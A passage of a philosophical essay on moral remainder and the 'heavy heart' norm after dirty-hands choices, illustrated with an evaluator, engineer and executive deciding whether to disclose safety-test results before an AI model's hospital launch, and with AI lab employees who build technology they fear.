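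Whether an act was right is a separate question from whether it wronged someone. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without permission to get an injured child to hospital, and dents it on the way. He was right to take it, but he still owes his neighbour for the dent. Similarly, the evaluator can be right to disclose and still owe the engineer something.

This also solves a puzzle raised in Philosophy Now's *When Worlds moral and causal Collide*. If you miss dinner with a friend because of a more urgent duty, you owe the friend an explanation and an apology, but it is unclear what you are apologising for if you did nothing wrong. You can apologise for leaving the friend hungry and worried without saying that you should have come.

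The heavy-heart norm therefore depends only on Ross's more modest claim that an outweighed duty can leave something owed, not on Walzer's paradox. The argument from logic doesn't undermine Ross's claim, because two pro tanto duties don't entail a duty to do both. Even Nielsen could accept that the man should pay for the dent.

### Does it make people hesitate?

Machiavelli thought that a ruler must learn how not to be good. Someone who agrees with him might object that people with heavy hearts act too late or not at all. De Wijze quotes Stuart Hampshire's view that leaders owe it to their followers to be decisive, even if this compromises their own integrity. An evaluator who spends all of Thursday agonising over a promise may miss the last chance to warn anyone before Friday's launch.

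Williams replied that only people who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of holding back when they are unnecessary. Nobody's character gets every decision right, so we rely on habits, and he thought a habit of reluctance makes people less likely to slide into "happy acceptance of the intolerable." He wasn't asking politicians to look miserable. He also pointed out that when a group makes a decision, its members' habits determine which doubts anyone can mention. If the executive opens the launch meeting by saying "I don't like doing this to the hospitals," it becomes easier for someone else to bring up the hospitals.

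To see when this reply works, suppose a reluctant executive overrides 80% of the warnings that should be overridden and 20% of those that shouldn't, while an untroubled executive overrides them all. If a justified override does as much good as an unjustified one does harm, the reluctant executive does better when fewer than 80% of the warnings should be overridden. The share may be higher than that in a company whose staff raise alarms too readily, but an executive with a release date to meet will be tempted to think it is higher when it isn't.

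The objection is right about emergencies, such as an attack that is already under way, when there is no time for scruples about confidentiality.

### Three people

An evaluator who breaks a confidence fails the company and some colleagues, but doesn't owe them all the same thing. The engineer who built the filter may have spoken freely because they trusted that nobody would repeat what they said. The evaluator owes that engineer an explanation, and an apology if the report caused trouble. An executive who was honestly mistaken also deserves an explanation, but one who hid the results from the hospitals has little to complain about.

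Suppose the engineer who runs the serving system objects to the launch, but the executive overrules them and they switch the system on. The engineer may have failed the patients. Whether they should feel tragic remorse or plain guilt depends on why they helped. If they stayed because somebody on duty needed to know about the 3 bad runs and suspend suspicious accounts, they had a good reason that concerns the same patients, so remorse fits. If they only wanted to avoid an awkward conversation, they simply failed in their duty, and guilt fits. An engineer who would lose a visa by refusing is somewhere in between, because their reason is serious but does nothing for the patients.

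The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea from Jennifer Rubenstein, who studied aid organisations in refugee camps. Armed groups exploit the food and medicine, so the organisations contribute to violence if they stay and abandon suffering people if they leave. Rubenstein says they have "spattered hands" because other people's actions dirty them. An evaluator who stays to make models safer, while the company uses the evaluator's reputation to reassure hospitals, is in much the same position. The engineer who switches the model on is less like the aid workers because, although attackers would also have to misuse the model, switching it on is part of the launch and not a good deed that others exploit.

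The executive who launches despite the warnings may also have a good reason. Suppose the model will help doctors find tumours earlier, and this benefit outweighs the risk to hospital networks. The patients in those hospitals still bear a risk they never agreed to, and many will get nothing in return. Williams accepted that people who go into politics must expect some rough treatment, but he didn't extend this to victims outside politics. In the same way, a patient in intensive care has a much stronger complaint about a fast launch than a rival company does.

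Williams worried most about politicians who explain themselves to their victims and then sincerely believe that any remaining complaint is a misunderstanding. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how serious the safety risks were. If they are right, those executives may make the same mistake. An executive who thinks the hospitals would stop complaining if they understood the benefits has missed the point, because the hospitals may already understand them.

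If no attack ever happens, the executive has no injury to make up for. But the executive still gambled with the patients' safety, and should be no prouder than someone who drove home drunk and hit nobody. The executive still has a duty to tell the hospitals the truth about the risk and to get the missing test of the filter done.

### A feeling or a way of behaving?

One evaluator might cry all night and then send the regulator the entire test folder, including everyone's names. Another might sleep well, remove the names, and phone the engineer afterwards to explain. The engineer and the patients are better off with the second evaluator, so whatever the norm requires, it can't only be a feeling. People also can't produce feelings on demand, and outsiders can't check for them.

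The conduct is easier to specify:

- **Look for a less damaging way.** If the board would agree to a two-day delay, the evaluator should ask for that before breaking a promise.
- **Reveal no more than necessary.** A regulator needs the number of bad runs, not the engineer's jokes about the filter.
- **Warn colleagues where possible.** The engineer shouldn't learn about the report from an investigator, unless a warning would let somebody destroy evidence.
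- **Accept some of the cost.** An executive who exposes hospitals to a risk could give up the bonus for launching on time.
- **Repair what you can.** The company could pay for the hospitals to strengthen their networks, and the evaluator could tell investigators that the engineer had raised doubts about the filter.

The fourth of these doesn't apply equally to everyone. Walzer thought politicians with dirty hands should suffer some penalty for what they did, perhaps even accept punishment. Whistleblowers usually suffer far more than they deserve, losing their jobs and their health, and it would be cruel to expect them to welcome retaliation as their due. An executive who launches on schedule normally gains by it, and so has much more reason to give something up.

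Feelings still matter because they affect what people notice. Someone who doesn't care what happens to the engineer probably won't think of removing the name. Repair sometimes requires feelings too, since an insincere apology is hardly an apology. But feelings can also misdirect people. In an essay on moral self-indulgence, Williams discusses the suspicion that a person who refuses to do something distasteful has a "possessive attitude towards his own virtue." An evaluator who keeps calling the engineer in the hope of being forgiven has that problem, and makes the engineer look after the evaluator's conscience while also dealing with an investigation.

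### When a heavy heart becomes an excuse

Critics of the idea of dirty hands have long worried that bad people will use it to excuse themselves. De Wijze, who defends the idea, agrees that if it were mistaken, it would give "moral cover" to people who call their evil acts necessary and honourable. A person who says "I hated doing it" asks for sympathy, and often gets it, without doing anything for the victims.

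AI companies are an obvious place to look for people acting with a heavy heart. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." According to Fortune, Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, was appalled that employees would publicly say they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* quotes Hinton consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

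Continuing to build something you fear isn't always hypocritical. A person can honestly believe that a dangerous technology is coming and that it will be slightly less dangerous if they help. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, divides AI developers into those who "would rather be doing anything else" and those who love the work. He predicts that the first group will leave and the second will then go faster. If he is right, a company that drove out everyone with a heavy heart would be left with the people Williams thought least likely to hold back. But Williams also noticed that the argument for working from within has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures."

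One way to tell the difference is to ask what the fear has changed. If a worried employee and a cheerful one would train the same model, with the same tests, on the same day, the worry has helped no one. Carlsmith's post is a useful test because he is explicit about the danger. He published his low opinion of every company's plan for superintelligence, including Anthropic's. Before joining Anthropic, he negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and he said that losing that freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave. He also supports a global effort to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely.

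Somebody could check all of these in a few years, but they don't show that he was right to join. He believes that only the likelihood that someone else will build superintelligence could justify trying to build it, which is close to Hinton's excuse. He recognises the danger in this reasoning, and his example of a bad justification is someone who points out that others will build it regardless but really just wants "to be part of the action." He is also wary of arguments for joining that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would badly hurt the business. Someone only looking for an excuse would probably have left out both points.

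Repetition is another warning sign. An executive who launches once with an untested filter because of a real emergency may have faced a tragic choice. By the fourth launch with an untested filter, there has been plenty of time to test one, and the executive's sorrow has become part of the company's routine, even if it is as strong as it was the first time.

### What the norm changes

According to Williams, utilitarians think distaste for a justified act is irrelevant to whether to do it, though it may be a "reassuring sign of good character." On this view, whether people act with a heavy heart affects only how we judge them. We would think less of an evaluator who enjoyed getting the engineer into trouble, but the report to the regulator would be just as right.

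This is true of the feeling, but not of the conduct. In the invented figures for the hospital launch, a careful report did 15 units of harm to others and broke a promise worth 10, so disclosure was permissible when the danger was above 5%. Suppose sending the whole folder would do 25 units of harm, because it names colleagues and contains answers that attackers could use. Sending it would then be permissible only if the danger were above 7%. The evaluator thinks the danger is 6%, so the careful report is permissible but sending the whole folder is wrong.

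Looking for a less damaging way can also change the answer. If the evaluator asks the board for a two-day delay and gets it, she may no longer have a reason to disclose anything. An executive who looks for alternatives might find that suspending accounts after three blocked requests removes most of the risk, and that launching without this precaution was never justified. The conduct is required because people who skip it often don't have the good reason they think they have.

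In other cases, every alternative has failed and the evaluator has already written the most careful report possible. The norm then affects only what the evaluator does after the decision, such as calling the engineer. Nobody can require the evaluator to feel terrible during that call. But if the evaluator doesn't think to call, colleagues have a good reason to be careful about what they tell the evaluator in future.
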